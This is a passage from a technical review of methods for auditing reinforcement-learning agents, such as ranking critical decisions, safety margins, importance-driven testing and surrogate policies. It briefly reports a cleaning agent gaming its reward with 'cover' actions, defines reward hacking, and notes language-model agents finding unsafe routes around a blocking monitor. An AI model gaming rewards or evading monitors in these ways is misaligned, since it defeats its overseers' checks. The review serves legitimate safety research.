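To test their ranking, Pouget and colleagues built pruned policies, in which the agent follows its original policy in the highest-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. They increased the share of states where the agent follows its original policy until it recovered 90% of its original performance, measured relative to random play for Atari games. The table gives the smallest share needed in some of the environments, with "repeat the previous action" as the default.

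| Environment | Share of states, ranked | Share of states, random order | Share of steps, ranked | Share of steps, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
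| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The share of states is the proportion of states in which the agent keeps its original policy, counting each state once however often the agent visits it. The share of steps is the proportion of steps in a run on which the agent uses that policy. If an agent spends 90% of its time in ten out of 100 states, keeping the original policy in those ten means keeping it in 10% of states but on 90% of steps. Similarly, the pruned agent in Space Invaders takes the default action in 70% of states but on only 7% of steps. In CartPole, the agent visits the important states less often than average, because a good agent seldom lets the pole lean far. Ranking states by how often the agent visits them does well on the share of states but poorly on the share of steps.

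The results look much less impressive when measured by the share of steps that still use the original policy. The pruned agents recovered 90% of performance in 17 of the 23 Atari games, but in 13 of those they used the original policy for at least 84% of steps. In Phoenix, a random order needed slightly fewer of these steps than the ranking did. The test also favours the ranking, because Pouget and colleagues report the best of their four formulas at each point, with no such selection for the random order.

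The share of states matters more to an auditor than the share of steps if one check can cover every visit to a state. Ten per cent of Breakout's states would then be a manageable list. But a state here is a group of screens that look alike at low resolution, and the right action may differ within the group. If the auditor has to check each decision separately, the share of steps is more useful.

The pruned agents never recovered 90% of the original performance in six games: Alien, Bank Heist, Boxing, Chopper Command, Road Runner and Yars' Revenge. In Alien and Boxing, they didn't recover even half. This is partly because the pruned agent takes the default action in any state that never came up during the ranking. In Boxing, 75% of the states it visited were new, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance. The ranking may have been accurate for the states it included, but it covered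 too little of the game.

Better grouping of states can reduce how often the agent uses its original policy. For Breakout, Pouget and colleagues also grouped states by the rough positions of the ball and paddle. The agent then needed its original policy in 40% of the states instead of 10%, but used it for only 41% of its moves instead of 54%.

Performance can also drop as more of the agent's original decisions are restored. One restored decision can lead the agent to a state where the next decision it needs is still replaced by the default action. The published curves don't show these drops, because each point gives the best result at that share of restored states or any smaller share.

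### Measuring the effect directly

McNamee and Chockler replace one decision at a time and measure the return instead of counting passes and failures. If the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the effect of the decision is

C(s, a) = E[R | action a at step t] − E[R | random action at step t]

where the agent follows its policy at every other step. If the agent always picks the action with the highest true value, this is the same as best minus average, but it comes from what happens in the environment instead of from the agent's estimates. An effect of zero means that a random action does equally well on average, so hopeless states such as C get the score they should. McNamee and Chockler tested the method on 20 small mazes with lava, where it did about as well as fault localisation in the pruning test but no better.

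An auditor who has only recorded runs can't replace decisions. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict a run's final reward from its states and actions, then identifies the time steps that the prediction depends on most. This needs no access to the policy or its values, but a step that helps predict the result may not have caused it. The paper therefore checks its rankings by replacing actions. It finds the longest unbroken stretch among the highest-ranked steps in a run and replays the run up to the start of that stretch. The agent then acts at random for the length of the stretch and finishes the game using its own policy.

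In a later version of the score for this test, where higher is better, a ranking gets

log(d/d_max) − log(l/L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the run. If five random actions out of 100 turn a certain win into a loss, the score is 3.0 with natural logarithms, and if it takes 20 it is 1.6. The test ignores high-ranked steps outside the longest stretch. If the important decisions are scattered, it may examine only one of them.

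Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network, the mask, to find steps at which the agent can safely act at random. At each step the mask sees the current state and either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a different, random one. The training minimises

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected return. Since a mask that never intervenes would satisfy this perfectly, the training can also include a bonus for intervening. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action alone. In Pong, for example, it mostly lets the agent act freely when the ball is approaching and randomises its actions when the ball is flying away.

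Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most. This is weak evidence by itself, because in five of the games the bonus for intervening had a weight of zero, so nothing in the objective discouraged a mask that intervened very little. In a more informative experiment, the agents acted at random in the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's ranking, 63 with EDGE's and 36 with a ranking by best minus average. In the board game Breakthrough, it fell by 89, 7 and 19 points respectively. StateMask also did best in the test that Guo and colleagues designed. Both experiments favour StateMask to some extent, because they measure the damage from random actions, which the mask learns to avoid.

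StateMask's advantage over other ranking methods shrinks as more actions are replaced. In StarCraft II, a strategy game, the agent lost 83 points when random actions replaced its own in the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked highest, and between 70 and 77 when other methods chose the steps. At 30%, it lost 97 points with every method. An auditor who can examine nearly a third of the decisions may therefore gain little from StateMask's more elaborate ranking, at least in games like this one.

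Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which method's highlights best matched their intuition about a penalty-shootout game. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and 59% chose it for a weaker one. This shows that people find the selected moments plausible, but the participants did not have to find errors.

In a follow-up, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training. They assume that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, in any state. The masked agent can then never beat the original, so the mask can simply maximise its return plus a bonus α for each intervention:

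reward = r + α × (1 if the mask intervenes, 0 otherwise)

This cut training time by 16.8% on average, with similar scores on the replacement test. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to several agents that share information about the states they have masked.

RICE then uses the important states as extra starting points for retraining. In a driving simulator, the agent's score rose from 10.3 to 17.0 with states chosen by the mask and to 11.7 with states chosen at random. But when the agent restarted only from important states, using StateMask's original retraining method, its score fell to 7.6, apparently because it became too specialised in them. A ranking can therefore help direct repairs, even though it doesn't identify the mistakes.

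### Decisions that back each other up

Replacing one decision at a time fails when a second decision can make up for the first. Suppose the hospital robot calls the lift by radio as it leaves the ward and presses the lift button when it arrives. If the default is to do nothing, replacing either decision alone doesn't change the outcome, because the other still brings the lift. McNamee and Chockler's formula therefore gives both decisions an effect of zero, even though the robot never delivers the parcel if both are replaced.

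The method of Pouget and colleagues does better here because it replaces many decisions in the same run. Suppose the robot also has to choose the right ward, which is vital by itself, and a side of the corridor, which never matters. With μ = 0.2, the expected counts in 1,000 runs are:

| Decision | Failures in 200 runs with the default action | Failures in 800 runs with the policy's action | Ochiai | Effect of replacing it alone |
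|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ward | 200 | 32 | 0.93 | Certain failure |
| Radio call | 72 | 160 | 0.33 | None |
| Lift button | 72 | 160 | 0.33 | None |
| Side of the corridor | 46 | 186 | 0.21 | None |

The two lift decisions now stand out slightly from the corridor but are still far below the choice of ward. Their failure rate is 36% with the default action and 20% without it, a difference of 16 points. A third way to call the lift would reduce the difference to about 3 points, which is easy to miss in a noisy sample. A higher μ would make the joint effect easier to see, but more runs would fail for other reasons.

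StateMask would probably handle the pair differently. It can randomise either the radio call or the button press without losing any return, as long as it leaves the other alone. If it randomised each action half the time, it would sometimes remove both and lose return. The best mask therefore leaves one alone and gives the other a low score, and the choice between them is random. An auditor would see that calling the lift matters but might not realise that the robot has two ways of doing it.

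Pruning can reveal that a ranking has missed a pair of decisions like this. If the pruned robot keeps only its choice of ward, it loses both ways of calling the lift and fails every time. But the test does not identify the missing pair, and checking every pair takes a lot of computation. A run with 1,000 decisions has 499,500 pairs, before counting groups of three or more.

Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for such groups of decisions statistically. In one set of runs, they use the default action in most states and record which of the policy's decisions remained in the runs that succeeded. In another set, they keep the policy's action in most states and record which decisions were replaced in the runs that failed. They turn each record into a list of numbers, one per state. With the return R scaled to between 0 and 1, a state recorded from a successful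 run gets a weight of R², and a state recorded from a failed run gets R² − 1. They then reduce the weight of states that appear in many records, as search engines do with common words.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to find quantities that vary together, groups states whose weights tend to be large in the same records. Finally, Levin and Chockler run the agent with the original decisions kept in only one group at a time and rank the groups by average reward. In the lift example, both decisions would be missing from every failed run in which the robot had the right ward, so the method has a good chance of grouping them.

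In Krull, an Atari game, one version of the method recovered the agent's performance with fewer original moves than any other ranking. Levin and Chockler infer that the game has a set of states that are neither common nor individually important but matter together. That is plausible, although they did not test whether the method could find groups planted in advance. In Bowling, recovering performance with the groups took fewer states than with fault localisation, but ranking states by how often the agent visited them took fewer still. In many other Atari games, the method beat one of those two rankings and lost to the other. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods.

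A decision and its backup can fail together, because they often depend on the same information. If the robot wrongly believes that it is already on the right floor, it will neither radio for the lift nor press the button. An auditor who skips both decisions because changing either one alone has no effect would miss this error. Safety-margin methods, which randomise several consecutive actions, detect backups that are close together but not ones at opposite ends of a run.

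### How much the default action matters

The effect of a decision depends on the action that replaces it. At the top of the staircase, the robot turns left, which has a value of 0.95. Turning right has a value of 0.50, and going straight has a value of 0. If the default is to repeat the previous action and the robot was going straight, the decision has an effect of 0.95. If the robot was already turning left, the default is the same as its choice and the effect is 0. If the default is a random choice among all three actions, the effect is 0.47. StateMask excludes the agent's own action from the random choice, which would raise the effect to 0.70.

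When the default is to repeat the previous action, importance is concentrated on the moments when the agent changes its action. When a car brakes for a red light, the decision to start braking scores highly, while the decisions to keep braking score almost nothing. In MiniGrid, the states where the agent has to turn scored higher than those where it walks in a straight line. This suits an auditor who wants a short list of the points where the agent's behavior changes. A random default spreads importance over every step at which the agent has to keep braking or keep walking.

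A default action can also give similar states different importance. Pouget and colleagues point out that if the default in CartPole is always "move right", a state where the pole leans left becomes more important than one where it leans right, because moving right makes a left-leaning pole fall and straightens a right-leaning one. Grouping the two states together would then be a mistake.

Pouget and colleagues repeated the pruning test with random actions as the default and reported that this did not change their conclusions. Their figures suggest that the choice of default matters in some environments. With random actions, the pruned agent needed its original policy for 96% of its moves in Pong to recover 90% of performance, up from 42% with the earlier default. The share rose from 54% to 95% in Breakout and from 22% to 61% in CartPole, but fell from 97% to 71% in Phoenix. In Berzerk, Q*bert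 and River Raid, the agent recovered 90% with the earlier default but never with random actions. Both defaults were tried in 15 environments where at least one reached 90%, and the share changed by 10 points or less in only seven of them.

These results show to what extent an agent can manage without its own decisions, but they don't directly compare the order of the two rankings. An auditor should probably choose a default that resembles the failure they are worried about. Doing nothing is a good default for a robot that might freeze, while random actions may better resemble the behavior of a robot with a faulty sensor.

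### Important decisions and mistaken ones

An auditor who follows even a perfect ranking by influence may find fewer errors than one who samples states at random. Pouget and colleagues compared a strong CartPole policy, which scored 200, with a weak one, which scored 97. The two policies agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states and on about 64% overall. If there were 1,000 states, the policies would disagree in about 360 of them, but only 20 of those would be in the top 100. A random sample of 100 states would include about 36 disagreements.

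A disagreement may not be an error, because both actions may be acceptable in a state that hardly matters. The 20 disagreements in the top tenth might do more damage than the other 340 combined, but the experiment does not measure that damage. Cheng and colleagues note that restarting from an important state, as RICE does, is of little use if the agent already takes the best action there.

An auditor using replacement can find mistakes more directly by checking the sign of the effect. In the ambulance example, driving on has a true value of −20, slowing down −15 and pulling over 8. If the test environment includes ambulances, a random action has an average value of −9, so the car's decision to drive on has an effect of −20 − (−9) = −11. The negative sign means the car would do better by acting at random, which is strong evidence of a mistake.

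A ranking from the largest positive effect downwards would put this decision last. RICE's mask would also give it a low score, because randomising the car's action there both raises the return and earns the bonus. RICE's assumption that random actions never help is false at the point the auditor most needs to find. The original StateMask avoids some of this by penalising any change in return, in either direction. When Cheng and colleagues simply maximised the return with poorly trained agents, the rankings did worse on the replacement test.

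But gains and losses can cancel out even in the original version. Because the mask always substitutes a different action, randomising the ambulance decision raises the return by 16.5 on average. If the mask also randomises a good decision elsewhere and this lowers the return by 16.5, the total does not change and both decisions look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss states that offset each other in this way.

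Read literally, Pouget and colleagues' formula gives a high score to decisions where failures follow the policy's own action. This score is a poor measure of importance, but it helps identify decisions that may be wrong. An auditor could use the same four counts to list both the important decisions and the possibly wrong ones, preferably with a formula such as Tarantula that has a fixed value for "no difference".

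The second list still depends on the default action. To test a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest using "continue driving forwards" as the default and treating a crash as the failure. The car with the ambulance behind it was already going to drive on, so replacing that decision with the default changes nothing, and the decision's measured effect is zero. A default action can expose a mistake only if it sometimes does what the agent should have done.

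## Ranking decisions by the harm a wrong choice could do

Replacing an action measures what the agent's choice contributed, so the score depends on what the agent chose. In the ambulance example, a car that drives on gets an effect of −11, while one that pulls over gets 8 − (−9) = 17. The gap between the best and worst options is 28 whichever action the car takes, so an auditor who knows the true values can calculate it before the car acts.

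The agent's own value estimates don't measure this gap reliably, as the ambulance example showed. Grushin and colleagues estimate the possible loss by simulating several random mistakes in a row. Pranger and colleagues calculate it from an explicit model of the environment.

### Several mistakes in a row

Grushin and colleagues define the *true criticality* of time step t as the return an agent would lose, on average, if it acted at random for n steps and then went back to its policy:

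c(t, n) = E[R | policy throughout] − E[R | n random actions from step t, then the policy]

R counts only the rewards from step t onwards, and a random action can match the one the policy would have chosen. With n = 1, this is the effect that McNamee and Chockler measure. Larger values of n matter because many mistakes are harmless on their own. A car on a straight road can recover from one random turn of the wheel, but sixteen in a row may put it in a ditch.

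To estimate true criticality, Grushin and colleagues save the game at step t and let the agent play on. They reload the game, replace the next n actions with random ones and compare the returns. They repeat this at least ten times, until the average loss is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value. Each continuation stops after 459 steps, because a discount factor of 0.99 reduces any later reward to less than 1% of its original size. Even so, the measurements for two agents in each of two Atari games took about a week on a machine with one graphics card.

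They considered measuring the variance of the return instead, but it can put states in the wrong order. In a state with 21 actions, where the policy's choice is worth 100 and the other 20 are each worth −100, a random action loses about 190 on average and the variance is about 1,814. If the actions are worth −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action loses only 100 on average, but the variance is higher, at about 3,667. They also rejected replacing the agent's choice with the action it rates worst, because that action may not be bad. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier two-page version of the work, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) explain that they want to measure a policy's failings, which its own ratings may not reflect.

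### From a cheap score to a safety margin

True criticality takes far too long to compute while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues pair it with a *proxy criticality*, any score that a computer can calculate almost instantly from what the agent has observed. For an agent trained with APE-X, which learns action values, they used the gap between the highest and lowest value. For an agent trained with A3C, which produces action probabilities, they used the gap between the highest and lowest log probability.

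To measure how the proxy relates to true criticality, they then ran 1,000 games for each agent, picked one time step from each game, and recorded the proxy along with the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They picked half of the time steps at random and spread the other half across the range of proxy values, because high values are rare. For each proxy value and number of random actions, they estimated the loss that 95% of cases do not exceed.

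The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which this loss stays within a tolerance ζ that the user chooses. Suppose a state has a proxy of 3, and the estimates for that proxy are:

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that 95% of cases do not exceed | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A user who can tolerate a loss of 0.5 gets a margin of two actions, and one who can tolerate a loss of 1 gets a margin of four.

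This makes the score much easier to interpret but does not improve the ranking. Grushin and colleagues adjust the estimates so that the margin never rises as the proxy rises. Sorting states by margin therefore gives the same order as sorting them by proxy, except with many ties, so a dangerous state with a low proxy stays near the bottom.

The 95% guarantee also holds only on average over many states with similar proxy values. Among 10,000 low-scoring decisions, 500 could exceed the tolerance without violating the guarantee, and those 500 may be the ones an auditor most needs to find. A user can ask for 99% instead, but the margins will be smaller.

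### How noisy the proxy is

The proxy worked best in Beamrider, where the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. For the A3C agent, a single random action rarely did much damage unless the proxy was above 5, while 16 random actions were harmful even when the proxy was about 1. Still, with up to four random actions, many states with the highest proxy values were false alarms, with a true criticality of about zero.

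In Pong, the A3C agent scored almost the maximum, but its losses did not rise steadily with the proxy. Its network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with a proxy between 4 and 8. More strangely, the APE-X agent's 95% limit was almost always lower for 32 random actions than for 16. Random actions could leave the agent "confused", so that it lost a second point after they had stopped, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 actions than after 32.

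The limits were still about as reliable as intended. Grushin and colleagues tested them on 200 held-out time steps for each agent and game. The loss stayed within the limit in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent, the game and the number of random actions. A noisy proxy mainly makes the margins smaller, so safe situations look dangerous. The limits themselves are somewhat uncertain because each rests on the equivalent of only 35 to 51 samples. The researchers roughly estimate that a nominal 95% could be off by 8 to 10 percentage points. They also left out the 5% of samples with the highest proxy values, where data were sparse, so the lookup tables may not cover the most extreme states.

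### What "could prevent" assumes

Grushin and colleagues tested whether safety margins shrink before a disaster by running 100 games of Beamrider per agent and examining the margins leading up to the ship's destruction. The table gives the average margins.

| Agent | Tolerated loss | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
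| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below average four steps before the end. The APE-X agent's margins gave almost no warning at that point.

In 47% of the A3C agent's losses, the proxy one step before the ship was destroyed was among the highest 5% of all values, which correspond to the lowest 5% of margins. That is more than nine times the share expected from a random selection of the same size. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22%. Grushin and colleagues conclude from the A3C result that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors.

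That conclusion assumes that one step before the end is early enough to intervene. By then there may be no action that saves the ship, and the experiment did not try any. It also assumes that the supervisor knows the right action and can take it within one step, which in an Atari game lasts a fraction of a second. People seem to intervene differently. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions and found that the gap in quality between the agent's action and the best available one was about the same in states where people took over as in states where they did not. People took over after progress had stalled or reversed for a while.

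The number of alarms matters too. If a game lasts 2,000 steps, alarms on 5% of steps come to 100 per game, and these include the final step in 47% of games. The supervisor would respond to more than 200 alarms for each chance to prevent a loss.

An auditor studying recordings can take as long as needed over each step, so reaction time is no longer a problem. But the decision that led to the failure may have come well before the last step. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) deals with a more direct way to find that decision, which is to work out which states in a failed run were still safe. The mistake is at the step where the run passes from a state the agent could still have kept safe to one it could not.

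True criticality is low just before the ship is destroyed because the agent's own action causes the loss, and random actions can hardly do worse. Grushin and colleagues expect the proxy to stay high if the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. The proxy, which takes less compute, can then be more useful than the true criticality used to calibrate it. Both scores are low in the ambulance case, so neither helps there.

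### Testing the most important states first

Pranger and colleagues avoid the agent's estimates altogether. Their method, *importance-driven testing*, requires a model of the environment, a formal safety requirement and a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The requirement comes with a threshold δ, such as a 95% chance of never hitting a building. The method then works as follows:

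1. For every state, calculate the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have. These are the *optimistic estimate* e_opt and the *pessimistic estimate* e_pes.
2. Classify a state as safe if e_pes is at least δ, and as failing if e_opt is below δ.
3. Rank the states by how much one choice could change the best outcome still available.
4. Ask the policy what it does in the highest-ranked states.
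5. Delete the actions it did not choose in those states from the model.
6. Repeat until the two estimates nearly agree in every state, or until the budget runs out.

The ranking formula is

rank(s) = maxₐ e_opt(s, a) − minₐ e_opt(s, a)

where e_opt(s, a) is the probability of staying safe if the agent takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible.

Suppose the hospital robot needs a 95% chance of not falling down the stairs. Every path across the hall leads to a junction, where the robot can take the lift, which is 98% safe, or go on to the landing. At the landing it can turn left, which is 99% safe, or go straight and fall. Testers start at the landing and find that the robot goes straight.

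| State | Estimates before testing | Importance | Estimates after testing the landing | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction | 0 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hall | 0 to 0.99 | 0 | 0 to 0.98 | 0 |

At first the choice at the junction hardly matters, because a robot that heads for the landing could still turn left there. Once the test shows that this robot goes straight at the landing, the choice at the junction matters a great deal. If the robot takes the lift, both estimates for the junction and the hall become 0.98, and both states are safe. If the robot had turned left at the landing, that test alone would have proved all three states safe.

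The pessimistic estimate is the lowest probability of staying safe among all policies that agree with the answers so far. The robot's actual policy is one of these, so its probability of staying safe is guaranteed to be at least that high. Each new answer rules out some policies, so it can never lower the pessimistic estimate or raise the optimistic one. The method proves the hall safe although nobody tested the robot there.

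### Results in three environments

Pranger and colleagues first tested an agent that had to cross a small grid without touching lava, which was surrounded by slippery tiles. The grid had seven by seven squares and the agent could face four directions, giving 196 states. With 33 queries to the policy, the method classified them all, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. When they chose the states at random but kept the rest of the method, they had to query almost every state. This agent had always started from the same place in training. A second agent, trained from random starting points, passed in every state where safety was possible after one round of testing.

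The second task, flying a drone between buildings in the wind, had 25,517 states and a threshold of 95%. The table gives the average time in seconds to check the whole state space.

| Wind noise | Ranked selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 269 | 1,793 |
| 0.25 | 320 | 2,227 |
| 0.5 | 1,264 | 2,570 |
| 0.75 | 1,383 | 2,844 |
| 1.0 | 2,422 | 4,016 |

Ranking was nearly seven times as fast in the calmest conditions but less than twice as fast in the windiest. Although the policies came from a method designed to make them safe, the tests found 15 states at a noise level of 0.75 and 775 at 1.0 where the drone behaved unsafely but could have stayed safe. In some other states that the tests classed as failing, no policy could have met the requirement, so an auditor should separate these from the agent's mistakes.

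In an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranking states and tested 20% of each group. If any test failed, they marked the whole group as unsafe; otherwise, they marked it as safe. With an average group size of 25, this method needed up to five times fewer tests and cut the time from 127 minutes to 86. Larger groups saved less because a single failure led them to mark more states as unsafe and do more testing around those states.

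With grouping, the auditor is no longer guaranteed to find every unsafe state. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe and the auditor tests five at random, the auditor has an 80% chance of missing it and marking all 25 as safe.

### Ranking for reward and ranking for safety

The same method can rank decisions by reward if it uses expected reward instead of the probability of staying safe. Pranger and colleagues did this on a street map of part of Barcelona, where an agent had to drive to the Sagrada Família. The method picked out crossings, where a wrong turn makes the route longer. In the lava task, they aimed to find the states where a wrong move could lead into the lava.

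Ranking decisions by reward can give the opposite order to ranking them by safety. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a short corridor with a reward of 10 and a long one with a reward of 2, both 99% safe. Later it can pass the stairs for a reward of 10 and an 80% chance of staying safe, or go around them for a reward of 9.9 and a 99% chance. The corridor choice has an importance of 8 for reward and 0 for safety, while the stairs choice has an importance of 0.1 for reward and 0.19 for safety.

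Designers can try to put safety into the reward by penalising accidents, but they often leave something out. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning agent that took two "cover" actions and delivered nothing, earning 23 on its training reward but 0 out of a possible 4 on the true one. Another agent, trained with an added constraint, also earned 23 but never used "cover", and it scored 2 on the true reward. A ranking based on the training reward would not identify the cover actions as harmful. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that rewards rarely capture every safety requirement. Their tests still define failure as an unusually low reward, partly because two of their four environments have no other failure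 condition.

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to importance-driven testing, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sort states by safety alone. A state is *safe* if every action has an acceptable risk, *critical* if only some do, *dangerous* if none does, and *unsafe* if the agent has already broken the requirement. They summarise the result as a decision tree that a person can read. In one highway simulation, they reduced a 232,216-entry table of permitted actions to a 57-node tree for classifying states, plus smaller trees that show which actions are allowed. They have not yet tested whether people understand these trees.

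Auditing by their categories can give different priorities from ranking states by the difference in risk between actions. With a risk limit of 5%, a state whose two actions have risks of 4% and 6% is critical, although the choice changes the risk by only two percentage points. If the risks are 10% and 90%, the choice changes the risk by 80 points, but the state is classed as dangerous instead of critical, so an auditor who looked only at critical states would miss it.

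### Errors that follow a pattern

Many failures of learned agents are systematic rather than random, so an agent can make the same wrong choice repeatedly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews research on two kinds of systematic failure. In *reward hacking*, an agent scores well on a proxy for the intended reward but badly on the intended reward itself. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a deployed agent pursues a goal that conflicts with the one its training was meant to instil.

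Suppose a robot has five possible actions and must go forward ten times in a row to reach the stairs. Ten random actions would take it there about once in ten million attempts, so the simulated loss would be close to zero, even though a robot that had mistaken the stairs for its destination would reach them every time.

Random errors can also be too large. A robot arm that copies human demonstrations is more likely to be slightly off than to swing in an arbitrary direction. Ciftci and colleagues therefore train a second network, an adversary, to find the small disturbance δ that does the most damage. Their score is the resulting rise in the likelihood of failure:

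C(s) = max over δ of Q_fail(s, a + δ) − Q_fail(s, a)

Here a is the demonstrated action, Q_fail is a learned value that rises as failure becomes more likely, and δ must stay within a fixed limit. When the arm picked up a hammer, this score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle. The variance of the action values and the gap between the best and average value both peaked during contact instead.

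To test the scores, Ciftci and colleagues gave high-scoring states more weight in training. Average success over four simulated tasks was 61.5% with their score, 49.2% with the variance, 46.0% with best minus average and 48.5% with equal weights. Their score brought no gain on one of the four tasks, inserting a peg. With a real robot arm and 25 attempts per task, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging up a roll of tape. These results are good evidence that the kind of error matters, but they measure improvement from training, not how many errors an auditor would find. Training the adversary also requires disturbing the robot on purpose, which took 50 attempts for the cubes and 150 for the tape and may be unacceptable where failures do serious harm.

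The pessimistic estimate in importance-driven testing covers every policy that fits the answers so far, including policies that make random, systematic or deliberately harmful choices. The method therefore does not need a theory of how the agent goes wrong.

### When the model is wrong or missing

That guarantee applies only to the modelled environment. If the model omits ambulances, the method can prove that a car is safe even though the car will block ambulances on real roads.

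Small inaccuracies also add up. For models estimated from data, *RECREG* (2026) derives a bound on the error that grows with every step. If the estimated probability of any event at the next step may be wrong by up to 0.001, the error could reach 0.2 over 200 steps, the horizon used for the skiing game. A proven 95% chance of staying safe would then guarantee only a 75% chance in reality.

Researchers can build fairly large models when the task is narrow. *COOL-MC* (2026) checks a policy for maintaining a network of bridges, using a model with 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The policy reaches only 22,394 of those states, and the tool can limit its checks to them.

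The same approach works for language models in equally well-defined settings. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each state to the model in words, converted its answer into an action and calculated the exact probability of an accident. Their environments were a frozen lake with 16 squares, a taxi that must not run out of fuel and a simplified stock market. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, and they showed the model only the current state.

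An agent on the open web doesn't fit this description. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the state of such an agent as its whole history of interaction, and an action as a sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token actions. Even if an auditor grouped these into a few types, the model would still need the probability of each result. Nobody knows how likely a stranger is to forward an email, or how a shop's website will respond after its next update.

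Another obstacle is that someone has to translate the safety requirement from ordinary language into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Simulating mistakes is also hard on the open web. Measuring true criticality requires returning to the same moment many times, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's state can leave outside consequences in place. For example, resetting an agent does not recall the emails it has already sent. Random actions in a live bank account could also cause the harm that the audit is supposed to prevent.

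*ProbGuard* (2025) builds a simplified model of an agent and its surroundings from a set of variables and treats each action as a transition between their values. Predictions from such a model cover only those variables. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. In one study they review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

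Without a model, an auditor can still use simpler signs of possible harm. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends directing human attention to robots that are about to make irreversible contact or are in states unlike those in their training. It also discusses a system that requests help when a state is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, with thresholds set to match the number of interventions available. The paper cautions that neither that system nor a human operator's judgement has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

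## Copying the agent into a simpler policy

A large neural network is hard to check formally and impossible to read, so an auditor can instead train a simpler policy, called a *surrogate policy*, to imitate the agent and then examine the copy. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. In a pole-balancing task, one question might be whether the pole leans more than two degrees to the right. The surrogate's *fidelity* is the share of decisions on which it takes the same action as the agent.

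### Learning from the agent's answers

The obvious way to train a copy is to record the agent's runs and teach the copy to choose the agent's action in each recorded state. This can go badly wrong in long runs, because the recordings only cover states the agent visits. If a copy of the hospital robot takes one wrong turn and ends up in the laundry, it has no examples to follow there and will probably make more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the resulting harm. If each of the T steps in a run carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the agent in a fraction ε of the states the agent visits, the copy's total penalty can exceed the agent's by up to T²ε. In a run of 200 steps, a disagreement rate of 0.1% allows an extra penalty of up to 40.

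Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), also collects examples in the places the copy goes:

1. Record some of the agent's runs and train a first copy on them.
2. Let the copy act, and record what the agent would have done in each state the copy reaches.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new copy.
4. Repeat, and keep the copy that does best on validation.

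The extra cost is now at most about uTε, where ε is the disagreement rate in states the copy itself reaches, and u is the most that one disagreement can add to the total cost if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the same run of 200 steps has an extra cost of at most 0.6.

That works when the agent can recover from a mistake. In cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, one wrong push can drop the pole and lose all later reward. In such tasks, u can grow with T, and the limit is no better than before. DAgger's usual training objective does not help, because it counts a disagreement that drops the pole the same as one that makes no difference.

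### Weighting disagreements by their cost

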